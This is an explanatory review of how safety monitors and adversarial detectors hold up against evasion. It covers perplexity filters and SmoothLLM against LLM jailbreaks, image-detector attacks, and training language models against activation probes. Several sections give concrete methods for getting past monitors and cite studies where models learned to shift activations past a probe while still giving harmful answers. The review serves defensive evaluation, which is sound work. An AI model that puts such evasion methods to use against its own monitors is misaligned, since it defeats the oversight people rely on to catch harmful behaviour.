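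Jain and colleagues tested this on five models with about seven billion parameters each. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter caught at least 99% of the attack prompts on every model, and a version that checked ten tokens at a time caught all of them. On ordinary instructions, the first version raised false alarms on an average of 6.3% of prompts, and the second on 8.9%, reaching 16% on one model. Jain and colleagues thought this was far too many false alarms for a filter that blocks prompts outright, but that the filter could be used to trigger other checks.

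Jain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge and added perplexity to the objective, as the general argument recommends. This usually works on images, but here the attack quickly became less effective as the weight on perplexity increased, until it did no better than a harmful request with no attack attached. Even at the largest weight that left the attack any effect, only 20% of the prompts got past the ten-token version. They called this a "stark departure" from results on images and attributed it to the weakness of the available methods for optimising text.

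The search failed, but that doesn't show there was nothing to find. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that informed attacks could have lower perplexity than natural prompts on a harmless toy task, where a model only had to avoid the word "purple".

A perplexity filter also measures how unusual a text is, which isn't necessarily related to whether it is harmful. Jain and colleagues deliberately set their threshold so that every plainly worded harmful request passed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) expects such filters to work only against attacks that people can't read as normal language, and warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, likewise reports that perplexity alone can produce many false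 alarms. The main advantage of these filters is that they need little extra computation, because the model already calculates the necessary probabilities.

### Changing the prompt to see whether the answer changes

The methods most similar to noise-response detectors change the prompt at random and examine the answers. *SmoothLLM* (2023) describes a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, changes some of the characters in each, runs the model on every copy and combines the responses into one. Its designers had noticed that the strings produced by automated attacks stop working after small changes. In their experiments, they changed 5% to 20% of the characters in those strings.

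The reason is much the same as for the adversarial cone. An optimiser tunes the string for its exact characters. If each character of a 100-character string has a 10% chance of changing, the whole string stays intact about three times in 100,000. An ordinary question with a few typing errors usually still gets the same answer, though. *Against The Achilles' Heel* reports that the defence cut the success rate of the type of attack Jain and colleagues studied to below 1%.

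*SmoothLLM* returns an answer without flagging anything, but *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) turns the same idea into a detector. It sends variants of the input to the model and treats the input as an attack if the meanings of the responses differ by more than a threshold. Zhang and colleagues designed 18 ways of altering text and images, 16 of them random, and found that the choice strongly affected which attacks the detector caught, so their default method combines several. The noise test for images was similarly sensitive to the strength of the noise.

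Both methods need several responses for each prompt, so they take far more compute than a probe or a perplexity filter. They also depend on small changes to the prompt breaking the attack. A harmful request in plain language means the same thing after a few typing errors, so the answers to it may vary no more than answers to a harmless question. The success rate of under 1% is for an attack whose strings depend on exact characters. Much like the 99% detection rates that Roth and colleagues reported for ordinary PGD, it comes from an attack that wasn't adapted to the defence. The rate could be very different for text optimised to keep working after such changes.

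## Does retraining the monitor against evasion close the gap?

A defender can retrain a monitor on the inputs that evaded it and redeploy it, but an attacker can then attack the new version. A high detection rate after several such rounds may only mean that the monitor has learned to recognise earlier attacks, so the important test is a new attack aimed at its final version.

### Twenty-five rounds on the same logits

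Hosseini and colleagues tested retraining on CIFAR-10 with their detector, a small neural network that takes an image's twenty clean and noisy logits as input. The detector had missed nearly all logit-mimicry images, but after training on such images it caught 62.7% of them. The mimicry therefore left differences that the detector could learn to recognize.

They then attacked the new detector directly. If p is the detector's estimate of the probability that an image is normal, the attacker minimises

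0.25 · (mimicry loss) + 0.75 · (−log p)

The second term falls as the detector's confidence that the image is normal rises. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 1.7% of the images.

They then retrained the detector for 25 rounds. In each round, they made 1,000 images to attack the current detector, then trained it on those and 1,000 normal images for five epochs (passes through the data). After the last round, they ran a new attack on the final detector. The table shows the results at a false positive rate of 5%.

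| Detector | Mimicry images flagged | Images aimed at that detector flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on mimicry images | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Retrained for 25 rounds | 83.1% | 2.9% |

Tests on mimicry images alone would have shown steady progress, but against the new attack, the final detector did worse than flagging 5% of images at random.

Hosseini and colleagues tested one network and one detector design, with 1,000 attacked images per round. That is too little to prove their conclusion that no such detector can be made robust, but there is good reason to expect this kind of retraining to fail.

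### What retraining can and cannot change

Let φ(x) be the numbers that a monitor reads from the model, and D the rule that turns them into a score:

s(x) = D(φ(x))

Hosseini and colleagues retrained the monitor, D, but didn't change φ, the statistics it reads. The values of φ that an attacker can produce within the budget depend on the model, so retraining D doesn't remove any of them.

Suppose φ is a single number that lies between 2 and 4 for normal ships, and a truck starts at −3. If the attacker can raise φ by at most 4.5 while making the classifier label the truck a ship, the truck reaches 1.5, which is below the normal range, so a retrained D can still catch it. If the attacker can raise φ by 6, the truck reaches 3, and any D that flags it also flags the normal ships at 3.

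Training φ itself might make it less sensitive to small changes in the image. If the same budget then raised the truck's number by only 2, it would reach only −1, and the monitor could still distinguish the truck from a ship. Adversarial training is meant to do this for a classifier.

### A detector that treats activations as a sentence

A detector that reads more of the network than twenty logits might have more to work with. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes one that reads five hidden layers of an image classifier. It converts each layer's activations into a list of numbers, all of the same length, and treats the five lists as the words of a sentence. A small network of a type designed to judge whether a text is positive or negative then decides whether the image is normal or attacked. The conversion and the text network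 are trainable, with about two million parameters, but the classifier stays fixed.

On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was above 0.99 for every standard attack tried against one of the two classifiers. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker the detector's gradient and ran 20 steps of PGD at the usual budget of 8/255, alternating between the classifier and the detector as targets. Detection fell to 50.67%, then recovered to 95.74% after five epochs of training on new attack images.

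The retrained detector was tested against a second attack, which combined the goals of fooling the classifier and evading the detector in every step. The detector caught over 98% of the images whenever the attack gave any weight to fooling the classifier, and 93.04% when the attack aimed only to evade the detector.

The 93.04% is a sign that the attack was poor. As in Metzen and colleagues' test, an attacker who isn't trying to fool the classifier can leave the photograph unchanged, which would give an AUROC of about 0.5. Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.981 for this attack, so the changes meant to lower the detector's score made the images look far more suspicious than the originals. Only 7.69% of the altered images fooled the classifier, which gets about 6% of unaltered images wrong.

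The attack also combined its goals crudely. It took the sign of each goal's gradient before weighting it, so the goal with the larger weight decided the direction in which every colour value moved. With a weight of 0.2 or 0.4 on the detector, the detector's gradient could slow a change driven by the classifier's gradient, but not reverse it.

Similar detectors have done much worse against better attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues, for instance, attacked the detector that reads dense-layer activations and evaded it on every image at this budget. Wang and colleagues' detector may be harder to evade, since retraining changed much more of it than Hosseini and colleagues could change in theirs. The recovery to 95.74% is weak evidence for that, because it was measured with weak attacks.

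### Training the features as well

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, trained whole detector networks against worst-case inputs. Each class has its own detector, which reads the image itself. The ship detector learns to accept normal images of ships and to reject images of trucks, frogs and everything else, even after an attacker has altered them to look like ships to it.

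For class k, with detector h and training loss L, they minimise the sum of two averages:

- over images x from other classes, the largest value of L( h(x + δ), 0 ) for any change δ within the budget;
- over normal images x of class k, L( h(x), 1 ).

Here 1 means "accept" and 0 means "reject". On CIFAR-10, the search for the worst δ used 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. It did not require the altered image to fool the classifier as well. This makes the detector's task harder than it will be in use, because a real attacker has to fool both.

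They used the detectors in two ways. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier chooses a class, and that class's detector then accepts or rejects the image. The generative version has no separate classifier. It chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is low.

In their own tests, increasing the attack from 20 steps to 500 lowered the AUROC of the first two detectors only from 0.922 to 0.920 and from 0.953 to 0.950. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, attackers needed an average change of 1.5 in Euclidean distance to get every attacked image accepted, compared with 1.1 for the dropout detector that had held up best in 2017. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 1.5 is about 2.7% of the pixel range per colour value. Images that fooled the generative version also began to show visible features of the class they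 were meant to imitate, so the attacker had to change some of what the picture showed.

The researchers who had reduced the noise test's detection rate to zero also attacked these detectors, which they initially expected to hold. They found a flaw in the original attack on the integrated version. Once an image fooled the classifier, the attack raised whichever wrong-class detector score was highest. If the classifier labeled the image "ship" and the attack raised the score for "frog", the attack used up part of its budget and gained nothing.

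For each of the nine wrong classes, the new attack ran 100 steps of PGD, first making the classifier choose that class by a small margin and then raising the score of that class's detector. It kept the best result. A similar attack worked on the generative version. The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%.

| Version | Under the original attack | Under the new attack |
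|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times cut accuracy by only about one more percentage point. These figures are probably close to the truth, because the detectors are simple and nothing suggested that their gradients were misleading, though a better attack could exist.

The generative version probably did better because all of its parts had been trained against attacks. In the integrated version, a very small change fools the ordinary classifier, so the attacker can use most of the perturbation budget to evade the detector.

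Training the features thus preserved some robustness under a fresh attack, which retraining a readout of fixed logits had not. The comparison isn't controlled, since Yin and colleagues also used larger networks and more training data. Detection also offered no advantage over ordinary adversarial training, since the 37% is lower than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' classifier achieved at the same budget without rejecting anything. Yin and colleagues say a major drawback is the large amount of computation needed to train and run a detector for every class.

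### Training a model against its own probe

So far the attacker has changed the input while the model's weights stayed fixed. A developer can also change the weights to lower a probe's score, for instance to make a language model less likely to give harmful answers. The optimisation has the same form as the attacker's, with the weights θ in place of the altered input:

minimise (task loss of θ) + λ · (probe score of θ)

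Training can lower the probe's score by changing what the model does or by changing only the activations the probe reads. Several studies have found that models sometimes learn to evade a probe in the second way while the unwanted behaviour continues.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests whether updating the probe during training prevents this. Its harmfulness experiments use two models that readily comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals the researchers had removed. They first fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from an existing dataset. They then repeated four steps up to 50 times:

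1. The model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
2. The probe scores the activations at every token of the answers.
3. A small update to the model lowers any score that isn't safely on the harmless side.
4. The probe trains again, from its current weights, on the updated model's activations for the original 1,500 labelled answers.

With z(h) for the probe's score on activation h, where a positive score means "harmful", the loss in step 3 is

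average over tokens of max( 0, 1 + z(h) ) + β · KL

A token with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary exchanges have moved from the original model's. It is similar to the perturbation budget, but it is a penalty rather than a strict limit and covers only harmless text.

The researchers compared this method with a frozen probe and with a new probe fitted from scratch after each update to the model. They also compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 non-linear probes that treats a token as harmful if any of them does. For the scores below, another language model rated, from 0 to 1, how much the answers to 40 new harmful prompts would help someone do harm. From each run, the researchers took the least harmful version of the model that kept at least 95% of its original performance on three general benchmarks.

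| Model | Probes | Before training | Frozen | Updated | New each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | One linear | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 non-linear | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | One linear | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 non-linear | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals intact scored 0.09.

When the probe was frozen, its loss fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless text were still easy to tell apart, but both had shifted towards the harmless side of the probe's boundary, so it no longer separated them correctly. Updated probes followed the shift, and their direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training.

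Retraining a simple readout worked far better here than it had for Hosseini and colleagues. A plausible reason is that their attacker always moved last, running 50 steps of PGD against a detector that could no longer change. Here the probe changed after every small update to the model, so a shift in activations that evaded one probe soon stopped working. But giving less harmful answers lowers the score however the probe changes.

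### Whether monitoring still works afterwards

To check this, the researchers fitted a new linear probe to each trained model and tested it on 250 harmful and 250 harmless answers it hadn't seen. They repeated this at every layer and reported the best AUROC.

| Model | Before training | After training with one updated probe | After training with 16 updated probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
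| Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The models therefore still represented the difference between harmful and harmless text in a form that a simple probe could detect. This result is useful because training could have scrambled the distinction.

But the check is weak evidence of whether a model has changed its behaviour. The models trained against frozen probes, which stayed harmful, got almost identical results, from 0.85 to 0.90. The test also used answers from a dataset, so it measures how well a probe detects harmful text that someone else wrote, while a monitor in use would have to detect the trained model's own harmful answers. Nobody trained the model or optimised a prompt against the new probe afterwards, so the probe wasn't tested against further evasion.

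In one example from the study, a trained Llama model was asked for a tutorial on making a bomb and offered a recipe for a "bomb dish". A new probe scored the answer as harmless on average but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers present this as evidence that the harmful concept remains detectable, but a monitor that flags a text by its highest-scoring token would raise a false alarm.

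Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had reached a similar result with models of about one billion parameters. When they retrained probes after training the model, the probes consistently regained high accuracy. Wehner and Fritz could not tell whether the model had stopped producing toxic reasoning internally or had only stopped expressing it. Toxicity is also easy to detect in the output, so their experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for deception, which may not be detectable there.

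In the 2026 study's honesty experiment, training with updated probes raised the share of answers in which Qwen3-14B avoided contradicting its own stated beliefs under pressure from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe. After training, new probes could still separate honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly on the kind of data used in training (AUROC 0.98 to 0.99). But on the benchmark used to measure the improvement, AUROC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

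### How well the new behaviour holds up

The researchers tried two standard attacks on the models trained for harmlessness. One adds optimised text to the prompt, and the other supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. With 16 updated probes, the harmfulness score under both attacks stayed at 0.01 for Mistral and 0.07 for Llama. The original Llama model, with its refusals intact, scored 0.10 and 0.59.

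*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* states that these tests cannot establish security because the attacks "are not adaptive to the probe intervention", and calls the results a promising proof of concept. The tests also measured only whether the model gave a harmful answer, so they don't show whether a prompt could produce a harmful answer and a low score on a new probe.

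The low scores don't always mean the model learned to decline. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers to harmful prompts in the selected models trained with updated probes. The models more often changed the subject to something harmless, wrote something that looked like compliance but contained no usable instructions, or produced broken text, which was especially common with Mistral. All of these responses satisfy the probe's score because it rewards the absence of harmful content and doesn't specify what a good answer would be. In the honesty experiment, the answers stayed coherent.

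The change was also easy to undo by accident. When the researchers trained the Llama models further on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, the score of the model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama model's score rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. They suggest, but did not test, that training with the probes had made only a small change to a model that was still harmful, and that the further training overrode it.

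## How should a claim that a monitor resists evasion be tested, and what is an evadable monitor worth?

A claim that a monitor resists evasion covers every input an attacker could produce within the budget, so one evasive input refutes it, while a failed attack shows only that one search found none. Tramèr and colleagues found that almost no defence papers in 2017 tried an attack adapted to the defence, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They still got past all thirteen defences they studied, using only well-known techniques, and concluded that the remaining weakness was in how people designed their tests.

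### Testing the whole system simply

Their first rule is to attack the complete defence with something close to plain gradient descent, and to add complications only if that fails, because it is much easier to find out why a simple attack failed.

Nearly all the apparent protection of a defence called mixup inference came from a poor test. The defence blends each image with randomly chosen others, in proportions of 60% to 40%, and averages the network's logits over 15 blends. On CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, the network scored 42.5% without the defence. With it, the designers reported 63.4% accuracy under an attack that ignored the blending and about 57% under an adapted one. The adapted attack made several adversarial images separately and averaged them, but averaging failed attacks rarely produces a good one. When Tramèr and colleagues ran 50 steps of PGD through the blending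 and the network together, accuracy fell to 43.9%, only 1.4 percentage points above the undefended network.

### An objective that improves while the attack fails

An attack also needs an objective that improves only when the attack gets better. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective inconsistent if it could be optimised perfectly without evading the defence.

Yin and colleagues' generative detector is an example. It has a detector for each class and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. They attacked it by trying to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. In the invented figures below, an attacker starts with an image of a truck, and the detector rejects any image whose highest score is below 4.

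| Image | Truck score | Ship score | Frog score | Designers' objective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Truck |
| Altered version A | 11 | 7 | 6 | 7 | Truck |
| Altered version B | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | Ship |

The objective favours version A over version B, even though only version B succeeds. The stronger attack that Tramèr and colleagues used picked a target class and first raised its lead over every other class. This lead is −4 for version A and 1 for version B. The attack raised the target class's score further only after that class was ahead.

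Roth and colleagues' attack on their own noise test, which rewarded extra confidence, had a similar fault.

### Signs that the search has failed

Some results suggest that the optimiser has failed, even though evasive inputs may exist. Tramèr and colleagues found several among the thirteen defences:

- An adapted attack does little better than one that ignores the defence, or does worse. The designers of ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, tried two adapted attacks that both did worse than their standard one.
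- Accuracy stays above zero at absurdly large budgets. One defence survived changes of half the pixel range on MNIST, which is enough to turn every image the same shade of grey.
- The system gives different answers to the same unaltered image. When Tramèr and colleagues ran the released model of that same MNIST defence, it misclassified some normal images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by resubmitting one.

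Masked gradients can produce such results too, and Tramèr's theoretical check can expose an implausible claim.

An evaluator also needs to know when to stop strengthening an attack, and an explanation for why it stalls is better evidence than the failure alone. Averaging the gradient over 40 random pixel deletions cut ME-Net's accuracy from 35% to 15%. Tramèr and colleagues then removed the deletion and reconstruction steps and attacked the classifier alone, but could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had made the classifier somewhat robust, so an attack on the full defence was unlikely to do much better.

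### Can one standard attack test every detector?

Tramèr and colleagues insist that researchers must design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence. Their informal "no-free-lunch" rule is that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack, the leading automated test at the time, had covered four of the thirteen defences they studied. It only partly succeeded against two that they defeated completely, and it could not be applied directly to detectors.

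Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, tried to build a general test for detectors. They reasoned that many detectors share one assumption, that attacked and normal images produce statistically different activations. Their attack therefore makes a whole batch of images together and minimises

Σ (loss for the target class of each image) + γ · Σ (MMD at each layer)

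Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two sets of activations are. Its square is the average similarity among activations from normal images, plus the average among those from attacked images, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. If those averages are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the squared MMD is 0.5. If all three are equal, it is zero. The weight γ balances evading the monitor against fooling the classifier.

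The attack made 250 images at a time, using 200 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255. A CIFAR-10 network assigned 97% of the images to the intended wrong class. Detectors that compared batches of 100 of these images with normal images flagged at most 3% of the batches, whichever layer they read. The same detectors had flagged every batch of ordinary PGD images, with only 50 images per batch. The attack had to match all the layers, because when it matched only the last hidden layer, detectors reading most earlier layers still caught 80% to 100% of the batches.

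The same images also hindered four detectors that judge one image at a time. The table shows the share of normal images each detector would have to flag to catch 95% of the attacks. Random guessing would have to flag 95% of normal images.

| Detector | Ordinary PGD | General attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density in the last hidden layer | 40% | 95% |
| Gaussian model of the last hidden layer | 34% | 92% |
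| Roth and colleagues' noise test | 56% | 88% |
| Nearest neighbours at every layer | 83% | 90% |

Kaya and colleagues didn't adjust the attack to any of these detectors, so resisting it is a useful minimum standard. But the noise test still performed slightly better than chance against it, whereas an attack designed for that test had reduced its detection rate to zero. The last detector was already poor against PGD, so its row provides little evidence about the new attack.

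The general attack was also less successful in harder settings. It fooled an adversarially trained classifier on 42% of images, and the strongest batch detector caught 37% of 300-image batches. When the attacker made the images on a substitute network, 46% still fooled the target, but a detector using the best layer caught 84% of 100-image batches.

Older attacks do not work against every new detector. Copying the activations of one normal image works well against detectors that judge images one at a time, but Kaya and colleagues found that, for most layers, batch detectors caught over 60% of the batches made this way. This supports designing attacks by hand. A detector needs no further testing if a general attack evades it, but otherwise it should still be tested against an attack designed for it.

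### A detector that follows activations through the layers

Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, tested their detector against two attacks adapted to it. The detector works on residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to the activations it receives. It feeds the size of each correction and its angle to a fixed direction into a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. On CIFAR-10, it caught nearly all of the ordinary attacks that fooled the network. Training the network to keep the corrections small usually improved detection when the detector had trained on the same type of attack.

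One adapted attacker knew the network but saw only whether the detector had flagged an image. With up to 10,000 evaluations, this attacker altered 16.5% of 1,700 detected images so that they escaped detection and still fooled the ordinary network. The figure was 6.8% for the specially trained network.

The other attacker knew which numbers the detector used. This attack searched for a set of numbers z* that the forest would accept, then tried to alter the image x to reproduce them:

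minimise −L(x′, y) + c₁ · ‖D(x′) − z*‖ + c₂ · ‖x′ − x‖

Here L is the classifier's loss for the true class y, and D(x′) is the set of numbers that the altered image produces. The attack converted 14% of detected images on the specially trained network and 16.5% on the ordinary network. Karkar and colleagues conclude that detection falls to 85% at worst, though the 16.5% result implies a slightly lower figure.

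The objective has two likely faults. The search for z* doesn't test whether any image near x could produce those numbers, so the target may be impossible to reach. Copying the numbers from a real image of the wrong class would at least guarantee that some image produces them. The loss term also has no limit, so extra confidence can keep improving the objective after the attack has fooled the classifier.

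Karkar and colleagues acknowledge that a different loss or an attack made for random forests could probably do better. They had to attack the network and the detector separately because the forest has no gradient, which only makes a successful attack harder to find. Their results suggest that an attacker who sees only the detector's decisions would need many queries and would usually fail, but they are much weaker evidence about an attacker with full access.

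### A detector that tests batches of images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares a batch of incoming images with a set of normal ones. Its score measures both how widely the last hidden layer's activations spread across the batch and how each image's activations vary under random noise. To set the threshold, the detector shuffles the two sets together many times and finds the score that chance alone would exceed 5% of the time.

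The test used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the usual one. The adapted attack raised the classifier's loss while lowering whichever score the detector used. The table shows the share of attacked batches that the detector flagged.

| Score | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread only | Adapted | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
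| Noise response only | PGD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| Noise response only | Adapted | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| Both | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both | Adapted | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

This is a more direct test than Karkar's because the attacker optimises the score itself. It shows that the spread score is easy to lower and that larger batches help the defender. The result for the combined score is harder to interpret. Its two parts may conflict. Zhou and colleagues partly suggest this when they argue that an attack can't easily become stable under noise and still work. But Yu and colleagues made a similar argument for their pair of tests, and a simple search along a line defeated both tests. A good next test would give the attacker normal images to imitate, with and without noise, as Hosseini and colleagues did.

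Zhou and colleagues also prove that the detection rate approaches 100% as batches grow, provided at least one of the two measurements differs between attacked and normal images. An informed attacker tries to remove that difference, so the theorem doesn't rule out evasion.

An attacker can also hide a few altered images among normal ones. Against ordinary PGD, the combined detector caught 90% of 50-image batches when 20 images were altered, but only 35% when 10 were. At this batch size, a 5% false alarm rate means about one false alarm per 1,000 harmless images. Zhou and colleagues propose using an alarm to trigger other defences or a human check, which suits a monitor that doesn't identify which images are suspicious.

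### What laboratories report about probes in use

Recent language-model probes come from developers who have live traffic to monitor, so their papers report false alarms and running costs in more detail. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. The probe scores every token and keeps a running summary of the conversation, so it can flag a harmful request or step partway through a long task. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) studies linear probes that detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

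| Probe | Harmless traffic | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Short coding prompts | 0.7% |
| Kramár and colleagues | Security questions that resemble attacks | 6.7% |
| Kramár and colleagues | Long conversations about security | 11.5% |
| Alfano and colleagues | Coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Alfano and colleagues | Mixed test sessions | 5.4% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Ordinary chats | 0.1%, set in advance |

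The rows come from different traffic and thresholds, so they can't be used to rank the probes. They show that the false positive rate depends heavily on how closely harmless requests resemble harmful ones. When Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack and 25 times the weight of a false alarm on a harmless security question.

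*Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while the model itself needs roughly 54 billion. In practice, the probe can slow the service more than these counts suggest. With 64 simultaneous users, Alfano and colleagues measured a 4.8% drop in output when the probe shared a processor with the model, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the drop to 0.6%, but raised the number of processors from four to five.

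That system holds back each token until its score arrives. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live models, instead avoids slowing the model by default when a probe that only observes falls behind, and the probe loses data. Operators who use this default should expect gaps in monitoring when traffic is heavy.

Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in test conversations, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The language models did better on isolated requests at low false positive rates. The researchers also replayed attacks on Beam by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The share of attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but 16 of the 88 harmful tasks still had at least one successful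 attack that the probe missed.

The attacker had received no feedback from the probe. Alfano and colleagues state that their test measures how well the probe intercepts recorded attacks, not what happens when attackers adapt to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* likewise compared its probes on a fixed set of attacks.

### The case for a monitor that attackers can evade

A monitor that is worthless against an attacker can still be useful for detecting accidental changes, because those changes aren't chosen to produce low scores. Kaya and colleagues demonstrated this with a detector for changes in a model's input data. When nobody was trying to hide it, the detector recognised artificial snow on photographs in every batch of 100. After an attack on the same detector, it recognised none, even with 300 images.

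Many attackers also reuse methods that others have published. Kramár and colleagues report that their selected probe missed 2.4% of harmful prompts altered with publicly available jailbreaks, compared with 42.5% of prompts that another model had individually disguised. Despite its poor result on the disguised prompts, the probe would still help a service that faces mostly copied attacks. An outsider who has to adapt an attack without seeing the monitor's score may also need many attempts, and each one could get their account blocked.

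A probe's score can also determine which requests go to a language model for a second check. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds: the system accepts a request that scores below the lower one, flags a request that scores above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either monitor alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of sending every request to Gemini, though the margins of error were wide.

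But in this arrangement, an attacker who gets the probe's score below the lower threshold also avoids the language model. Sending a random sample of low-scoring requests to the language model would reduce that problem. If the operator sent 1% of them, someone who made 200 evasive requests would have about an 87% chance of having at least one checked.

### The case against relying on one

A high detection rate on known attacks can lead people to trust the monitor against attackers it can't stop. Suppose 990 of 1,000 attacks use copied methods and ten come from people who have adapted to the monitor. If the monitor catches 95% of the copied attacks and none of the adapted ones, it stops 94% of all attacks. But if each adapted attack does 100 times as much damage as a copied one, the monitor prevents only 47% of the harm. An operator who saw only the 94% figure might remove another safeguard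 that would have stopped the worst attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues write that "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard" and would move research results on unaware attackers to an appendix. They were judging defences whose designers claimed white-box robustness, and their view is right for that claim. The developers of deployed probes mostly assume an outsider who lacks the model's weights, can't see the score and may lose access after being caught. Under that assumption, detection rates on copied attacks matter a great deal, as long as nobody presents them as evidence about informed attackers.

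The developers' assumption fails if the model's weights become public or if someone uses the probe's score to train the model. Alfano and colleagues are interested in using their probe during training, but say it is still an open question whether the probe would withstand a model that deliberately evades monitoring, especially when the score is part of the training objective.
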